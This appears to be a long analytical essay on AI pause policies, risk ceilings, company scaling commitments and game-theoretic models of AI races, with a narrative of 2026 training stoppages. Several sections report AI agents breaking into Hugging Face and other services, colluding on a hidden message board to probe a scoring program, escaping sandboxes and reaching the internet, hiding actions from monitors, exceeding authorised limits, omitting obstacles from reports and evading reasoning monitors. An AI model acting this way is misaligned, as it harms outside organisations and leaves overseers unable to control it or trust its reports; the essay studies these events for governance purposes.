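Better evidence about safety productivity would reduce the plan's five-year loss. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, the company could study for 7.5 months and then keep 39 percent of its chips for customers. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, although the two-year loss would still be about half, and the risk would be 8 percent instead of 2. Measuring safety productivity therefore has information value even if it makes no system safer.

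The plan relies on early lessons staying useful. If half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the company needs 1.07 times the assumed productivity, so it would exceed the ceiling even if Gan's assumption were exactly right.

A monthly ceiling on risk can also force developers to pause at a worse time. In the version of the scenario where stronger AI makes research more productive and early knowledge fades, a year's pause works best if it starts at month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk. Under a ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, and the best start in that range leaves a 32 percent risk. An earlier pause lowers the total risk more but doesn't protect the last few systems well enough to keep every month below the limit. A cap on total risk over the takeoff would avoid this problem, though researchers would still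 need time to learn enough to meet it.

### Who could measure 1 percent a month?

The ceiling's usefulness depends on how accurately the risk is estimated. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government appoint several outside assessors, give them the same access as employees, and take a weighted average of their forecasts. It compares its limit with the one in American aviation, where the chance of a catastrophic failure may not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times as high, and an AI accident could end humanity.

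Aviation engineers can test parts until they fail and study past crashes, but assessors of AI would have almost no such record. A company whose true risk was 5 percent a month would still get through a year without catastrophe 54 percent of the time, so a quiet year couldn't show that it was under a 1 percent limit. *Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper on analysing frontier AI risk, says that nobody can list all the relevant events, since many possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them. It recommends alternating between writing scenarios and estimating their probabilities and losses. That would make the assessors' reasoning easier to check, but the probabilities would still be judgements.

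Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. Suppose the limit on monthly risk is 1 percent, and one assessor puts a company's risk at 0.05 percent while another puts it at 5 percent. With equal weights the average is 2.5 percent, and the company has to slow down. If the second assessor has less than 19 percent of the weight, the company passes, so whoever sets the weights is in effect deciding whether development continues.

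The assessors would also have to agree on what they were forecasting. The AI Futures Project describes several possible thresholds for an AI takeover, from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. The early thresholds are more useful because a government could still intervene, but they are vaguer and harder to agree on.

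Warning signs short of a takeover could help. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) reports that existing studies mostly measure isolated failures, and that it is unclear how to combine these into one measure of risk. Using its own method, the paper found differences among 13 frontier models that capability alone did not explain. Such comparisons could help an inspector decide which of two models is riskier, which is easier than putting a monthly probability on either.

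Existing assessors have not tried to estimate such a probability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has published a risk report based on information from several companies, but without numerical estimates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this gap and lists other weaknesses in its preferred rule. Companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, and an assessor who gave in would be hard to catch, because nobody can prove that a forecast was biased. Cheating on shares of computing power leaves clearer evidence. A government could also use the rule to punish a company it disliked.

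Some rules need no estimate of total risk. The think tank IFP proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research likely to be dangerous and setting a threshold for each. Once a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. Inspectors would have to recognise an activity, which is much easier than forecasting a catastrophe. The hard part is choosing thresholds that a company would cross before it has already run the risk.

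## Conditional pauses in practice

Some AI companies already have their own thresholds for pausing. Under *staged scaling*, a developer keeps building stronger systems until a predefined danger sign appears, then pauses until it has put certain safeguards in place. It doesn't have to know today how dangerous its systems will become, but it must recognise the sign when it appears and pause as promised.

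Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels based on those that laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes. The company promised to pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could prepare the protections for their level. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called such promises *if-then commitments*. In one of his examples, if a model can talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must keep customers from easily getting that help, and delay if it can't.

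People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do if it does. A company that expects never to see the danger sign gives up almost nothing by promising to stop. It mainly has to write the tests and prepare the safeguards early, because a company that starts only when the sign appears will have to stop for longer.

### The parts of a commitment

One such commitment is OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks, which is triggered when a model reaches a level of ability called Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Internal evaluations and expert judgement determine whether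 a model has reached this level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks from a model at the High threshold before releasing it. At the higher threshold, Critical, the company must also reduce the risks during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies the standard.

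OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations under the oversight of a board committee, so the people who run the business also decide when work may resume.

Conditional pauses are usually vaguest about resuming, but an earlier case shows what it can involve. OpenAI had paused internal use of a system that worked on long tasks. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the company wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen, and retrained the model after finding that it remembered instructions less reliably over long sessions. OpenAI also let users inspect what the system had done. If a monitor halted a session, the user could review the case and decide whether to continue.

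### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which is built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The new version dropped the promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises the reason as a claim that the world ends up less safe if one laboratory stops while its rivals continue.

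Rivalry may well be a good reason to keep going, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. Its promise had since become harder to keep. A pledge to stop is easy to keep while the danger sign is years away and gets harder as it approaches, so a company that can rewrite its pledge at any time is most likely to do so just when the pledge would require it to stop.

The condition about a lead also makes a pause unlikely. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage Amodei wrote in November, which says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months doesn't count as a significant lead, the condition will hardly ever be met. In Anthropic's defence, a company that no longer believes it would keep a promise does better to say so than to leave the promise in place and break it, because outsiders can then at least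 plan around its actual position.

### Six stoppages in five months

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed parts of their work at least six times. Several of these affected *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The last affected *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

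| Company and date | What set it off | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, July | A review found that Claude had hacked three organisations | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
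| OpenAI, 7 August | Tests could not rule out Critical ability in a new model, Astra | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Until each piece of work complied |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet safety standards | The model's release | Still held back on 18 November |
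| Anthropic, November | The company raised its own standard | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test's scoring program worked. They used stolen credentials and a flaw unknown to Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also hacked four other services.

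OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could restart. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on large training runs, because it considered these the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

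OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the investigators find a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored.

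Before restarting its largest training run, OpenAI did smaller ones to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. This is a sensible way to learn by doing, since less is at stake in a small run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the large run restarted on 28 August under the new safety and security requirements.

OpenAI also restricted what its models could do inside the company. If those restrictions hold, a late pause carries less state hazard than Gan assumes.

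### Danger signs that nobody saw in time

Anthropic announced its own breaches on 30 July, after staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The runs dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The environments were misconfigured, so models meant to attack practice targets could reach real ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

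Google had a similar problem. In September it reported that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May. KTVU notes that the disclosure came after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A commitment to stop when a danger sign appears does little good if the company finds the sign months later or keeps it private, as with the test that fails unnoticed in the two-period example.

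OpenAI's handling of Astra came closest to the procedure that the 2023 policies described. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model. The next day it announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required the slowdown. OpenAI acted before it had shown that the model had crossed the threshold, which is the more cautious reading of its rule.

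The slowdown was still brief. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads remained paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, the company began releasing the model, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. In the meantime, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical, which obliged the company to add protections, and it added them quickly. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, they included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything it does, and a required alignment evaluation before anyone at the company uses it.

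### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training exploited a configuration error in the service that looks up internet addresses. It gained limited internet access and, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reached a public chatbot. In August, OpenAI had said that its new network controls would keep a single compromised workload from reaching the internet by itself. The escape is good evidence that the conditions for resuming in August were too weak or that the company had not fully met them.

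OpenAI had also become faster at noticing trouble. In July, it took about a week to work out that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on the day of the escape.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The agents used these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could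 "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than having found no route at all.

One flaw, in the widely used data-compression program Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. So OpenAI learned something from the pause that was useful to many organisations outside AI.

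Training resumed on 1 October, but without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, because the company cannot yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during training. OpenAI has also built a shutdown system called Control Room, which, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

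Outside confirmation was incomplete and came three weeks after training had resumed. On 22 October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

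Almost everything OpenAI learned in those 11 days was about containment, or how to keep a misbehaving model inside its environment. Engineers can find and patch a hole in a network in days. It is harder to work out why a model looks for the hole, and a pause of a week or two was unlikely to be long enough to do so.

### A release that never came

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company scrapped the release because the model did not meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns. This is the clearest case of a company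 heeding an internal test at its own expense, because the model was finished and OpenAI could have sold it.

By late November, OpenAI had already released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own report found that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because evaluations become more misleading as models improve.

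His reading is plausible, though hard to prove. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring and containment between the two models, and a developer may reasonably release a model that is no better aligned than the last if the protections around it have improved. But monitoring a model's reasoning becomes less useful as models get better at evading it.

Anthropic's delay in November differs from all of these because no incident set it off. Amodei wrote that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000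 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to protect model weights from theft.

Many of those employees came from the teams that make models more capable, so the delay changed what researchers were working on as well as when the next model would start. In Gan's model, a pause is much more effective when it also changes what researchers work on.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

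On 28 September, midway through its 11-day pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes a stricter condition for continuing. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a full argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear power stations. The company's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehaved.

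The if-then commitments of 2023 let a developer continue unless it found evidence of danger, whereas a safety case requirement makes it stop unless it has evidence of safety. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is unclear, as it is most of the time for frontier AI, the first rule lets development continue and the second stops it.

In the two-period example, one system in ten is dangerous and a safe system is worth 100. Suppose, for illustration, that tests expose half of the dangerous systems, positively clear 40 percent of the safe ones, and give unclear results for the rest. About 8.5 percent of the unclear systems are then dangerous. Building them is worthwhile if a catastrophe costs less than 1,080. If it costs more, the stricter rule is better, and the developer should wait for proof of safety. The earlier example used a cost of 400,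 which favours the looser rule, but extinction would surely cost more than 11 times the value of one safe system.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. By 18 November, it said it had introduced safety cases and that each model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. It added that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions. A safety case would restrain a developer most if someone outside the company had the power to reject it.

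### Planned and improvised triggers

Of the six stoppages, only the August slowdown on Astra clearly followed a trigger that the company had published beforehand. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how a serious incident can fall outside such triggers. OpenAI's framework defined danger by a model's capabilities. Astra took no part in the attack, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High, so the rule that applies during development had not yet taken effect. At that level, OpenAI's commitment covered only a model's release, but the agents still did serious harm.

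The September pause was partly planned. Since August, staff had been expected to halt any activity that set off a serious alarm if they couldn't clear it in half an hour. Stopping all training and evaluation of the company's strongest models went well beyond that rule. OpenAI had a safety standard that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of, but outsiders could not have said in advance what result would block a release. Anthropic set its November standard shortly before applying it.

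Improvised pauses can respond to unexpected dangers. Nobody in 2023 would have written a rule about 1,200 agents using a secret message board, so a company that could stop only for reasons it had foreseen would have carried on in July. OpenAI also turned its improvised responses into standing rules. But an improvised pause depends on how managers feel at the time, and it gives rivals, regulators and employees no commitment to hold them to. A workable policy probably needs published triggers for dangerous behaviour as well as for dangerous abilities, with room to stop for other reasons.

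### Can a developer be trusted to stop?

The companies did better in 2026 than a cynic would have predicted. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it withdrew a finished product. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, even though it had new shareholders to satisfy.

Yet these pauses are weak evidence of what a developer would do in the case that matters most, when the warning is private and ambiguous and the right response is to stop for two years. Most of them were easier decisions. A company whose agents have just hacked another firm has commercial reasons to stop, because it faces lawsuits and lost customers, and its own systems are at risk. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called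 the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No company paused long enough to lose its place in the market.

The two-period example shows how far a company's interest can differ from everyone else's. With its payoffs, society should build a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 percent. A company that receives half of the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm would build it at any chance below about 56 percent. If a test suggested a 40 percent risk, society would want the company to stop and the company would want to continue, even if everyone were honest. The gap is narrower for extinction, because managers would die too, but they would still weigh their own lives against their own gains and leave out most of the other people affected.

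Amodei's September essay set out three steps. The first was to put independent evaluators inside each company with the same access as an employee, and the other two were coordination within the industry and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). The groups may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to test whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but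 not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The access is still well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell the company before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees with something to report. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

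Even with full access, evaluators could only report what they saw. Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, therefore called for laws that would let regulators block a company's releases and its internal training. He still opposes a general halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This if-then commitment depends on what the company's leaders believe, which nobody else can observe.

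Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different plan a few hours later. They want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before each new model crossed a limit, and the limits would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing in the autumn without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

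The proposed yardstick combines perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The plan also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

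## Waiting when rivals may not wait

OpenAI complained that its autumn pause put it at a disadvantage, and the same concern applies to any option that several competitors share. While a developer waits for a safety test, a rival may launch first, and the test result may then be of no use.

Competition reduces the value of waiting step by step. Suppose two companies plan to launch in December. Each would gain by launching in November and taking the market, so both move to November, and then to October for the same reason. They stop moving their launches earlier only when being first is worth no more than being second.

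In the two-period example, a one-in-four chance that a less careful rival launches first cancels the gain from waiting for the half-reliable test. Waiting is then worth 66.5 × 0.75, or about 50, the same as building now. If four such rivals could each launch independently, each one's chance of launching would have to be below about 7 percent for waiting to be better than building now.

The limit on the chance of a rival's launch also depends on how careful the rival is and on whether the decision-maker minds who wins:

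| Rival's chance of causing catastrophe | Limit if she values a safe system whoever builds it | Limit if she values only her own |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, the same as hers | 87 percent | 16 percent |
| 20 percent | 25 percent | 12 percent |

In every case, she loses 400 if a catastrophe occurs. If the rival is as careful as she is, society should wait unless the rival is nearly certain to launch, but a company that wants the prize for itself should hurry once the chance of a rival launch passes 16 percent.

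These limits assume that building now keeps the rival from launching. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 did not stop other companies from building competitors. If the rival would launch either way, building now only adds a second risky launch. Someone who values a safe system no matter who builds it should then wait, however likely the rival is to launch.

### A ruin that both racers share

The bleakest analysis of this problem comes from the finance scholar David Tan. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he first circulated in December 2025, models two countries racing to launch AGI. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of launching, and D the cost of ruin to each country. S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The country that launches first expects

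(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

and the other expects

S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The payoffs from leading and following include the same loss from ruin, so it cancels when a country compares them. Each country launches as soon as V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S) × π], a threshold that doesn't depend on D. But launching has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π) × D] / [(1 − S) × π]. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

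Suppose that launching costs 10, the system is 90 percent safe, and the loser gets nothing:

| Cost of ruin to each country | Prize at which they launch | Prize at which launching pays for the winner | Prize at which it pays for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 11 | 56 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |
| 4,000 | 11 | 456 | 900 |

Making ruin worse leaves the launch threshold at 11 but widens the region in which countries launch at an expected loss. If ruin means a loss of 1,000 and the prize is 100, the winner expects to lose 20 but launches anyway, because it expects to lose 100 if the other country launches first.

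Ordinary investment races are less destructive because a firm can lose no more than it spent. Tan cites Weeds (2002), who found that rival firms may all hold back when uncertainty is high enough. He also contrasts his race, in which holding back offers no protection, with the Cold War, when a country that held its fire could expect to survive. The damage from a nuclear war therefore discouraged a first strike.

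### When the ruin does not cancel

Both countries would get 0 if neither launched, which is better than −20 or −100. Tan leaves this outcome out of the comparison because he models a race already under way, in which each country assumes the other will launch. He contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation on the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

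The cancellation also requires the chance of ruin to be the same whether a country launches or holds back. In Tan's formula for π, systems become safer as researchers have more time, so if one country's restraint delayed the first launch even slightly, the total chance of ruin would fall. D would then re-enter the comparison, multiplied by the size of that fall. In the example with a prize of 100, launching is worth 80 apart from the ruin. Giving up that 80 to lower the chance of ruin by one percentage point would be worthwhile if the country's loss from ruin exceeded 8,000. For a five-point reduction, the threshold would be 1,600.

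So a worse catastrophe does deter a country that believes its own restraint makes a difference. Tan says the cancellation holds for any number of racers. This probably becomes more accurate as the number grows, because one developer among ten can delay the first launch much less than one of two can.

D also returns if the racers differ in how careful they are. Tan adds a "saviour premium" to the gain from launching first, equal to

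D × (π_self − π_rival)

Suppose ruin means a loss of 400. A racer who thinks her own system is 90 percent safe and her rival's is 80 percent safe gains 40 by keeping the rival out, so she would launch even a system with no economic value. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason she has to hurry. Her rival, if he shared her estimates, would hold back until the prize reached 62.5. The danger comes from racers who each believe they are the careful one. Tan observes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing in this way, though they cannot all be right.

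### Warning shots, liability and shared prizes

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, such as a market crash or a hospital power cut, would not frighten developers into slowing down, though many people expect it would. It might convince them that ruin would be worse than they had thought, but the size of that loss, D, does not affect when they launch, and developers who trust their own safety work would speed up. He expects a disaster to help only if it is bad enough to make governments change the payoffs.

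A disaster would also teach developers how likely ruin is, as well as how bad it would be. In Tan's model, even the likelihood makes little difference. If the racers' estimated chance of safety fell from 90 to 50 percent, the launch threshold in the example would rise only from 11 to 20. But his prediction fails wherever restraint lowers the total risk. OpenAI and Anthropic did briefly halt work after their models' break-ins in 2026.

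One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is a private liability that falls only on whoever launches. A developer would put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond beforehand and forfeit it for launching without an independent safety certificate. His formula sets the liability at 2D, the combined loss to both racers from ruin, which is 800 when D is 400. He accepts that nobody could post twice the loss from global ruin, so he sees the scheme as most useful for disasters that people would survive.

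But his formula overstates the sum. Under the formula, a company pays the liability only if the system turns out to be misaligned, whereas the company would forfeit his proposed bond for any uncertified launch. If forfeiture is certain, a bond of 80 has the same effect as a liability of 800 that applies one time in ten. Even so, a tenth of the cost of global ruin is far more than any company owns.

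Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If D is 400, the loser's share has to be about 44 percent for the countries to wait as long as their joint interest requires. If the loser got half, being first would bring no advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" of this kind in 2020, under which the winner would redistribute AI profits. That could work between companies under one legal system, but Tan assumes that a winning country would dominate the loser militarily as well as economically, and a country that powerful could break its promise to share.

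### Firms that watch each other

Racers in Tan's model choose only when to launch. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms also divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

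Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. Mergers would also concentrate power over AI. In their model, firms decide only once, so no firm can slow down, see whether a rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't.

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two papers on watching and responding. Koh also co-authored the proposal for an adaptive speed limit. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until they decide to stop for good. All the danger is step hazard, so it ends when both have stopped. While the hazard is low compared with the profit from a better system, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. Once the hazard is high, each wants to stop if the other will.

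If firms can see immediately when a rival stops, every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no firm gains by changing its own) ends at or before a certain level of technology. In one numerical example, that level is about 3.5 on the model's scale, while a firm whose rival never advanced would stop at about 1.9. Visibility therefore limits the race but does not make it safe, since the chance of disaster on the way to 3.5 is 78 percent, compared with 44 percent on the way to 1.9.

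If news of a stop travels slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news rules out that equilibrium, but each firm is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. When each firm thinks the other may be a fanatic who will never stop, both race to the end even if neither is a fanatic.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume development. A safety threshold rises at a fixed pace, and disaster is possible only while the stronger firm's system is above it. Pacing means advancing no faster than the threshold. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own system improves, and β the rate at which it shrinks as the rival's improves. The outcome depends on the effective hazard,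 the constant hazard that would reduce profits as much as the changing hazard of a race does.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Race |
| Between the two limits | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Pace |

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of the top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms pace at much lower levels of danger. Greater danger favours restraint in this model because a firm that pauses lets safety catch up, which lowers the hazard it faces. In Tan's model, a racer's restraint does not change the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be easier still if firms cared about losses beyond their own profits.

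Companies could therefore restrain themselves without a government, but only if they believe the danger is high. If safety is already too far behind, the leader does better to race forever. Pacing also requires the leader to let its rival catch up, whereas Anthropic's present policy makes a pause depend on having a significant lead.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low hazards, no amount of openness makes pacing stable. At intermediate hazards, pacing can collapse if the delay between building and releasing a model is too long, and at high hazards it survives any delay.

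### How long a mutual pause can last

Governments could negotiate a pause that companies can't arrange themselves. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower to pause capability research while continuing safety research. It shows that such a pause becomes harder to sustain over time, even if both sides comply.

In his scenario, the follower is six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, the spread of ideas and methods from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's early progress and fades as the gap closes, so a follower that kept going after the leader stopped would need 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader would have those 12 months to notice a secret advance and restart its own programme.

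The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips. After a year of honest compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months, even though its systems are no better than when the pause began.

Gan then works out when each country would still prefer to comply. He gives cooperation a value of 2.5, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1. A cheat that the other side catches in time ends up in the race, so cheating is a bad bet if the chance of that is at least 32 percent. With inspectors who make *m* findings a month on average and a window of *w* months, the chance is

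1 − e^(−m × w)

A shorter window therefore requires more inspection, and each country will pay no more for inspection than it gains by avoiding the race.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperating after inspection costs | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
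| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. Before then, surprisingly weak inspection is enough to sustain it. At the start, cheating would be unattractive on average even though inspectors would take an average of about 31 months to find a violation and a country that cheated would succeed 68 percent of the time. But a government that feared successful cheating would demand much stronger inspection.

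The date is sensitive to Gan's inputs. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, there is no agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If the two countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause from 2035 to 2040 would need cooperation to last 60 months.

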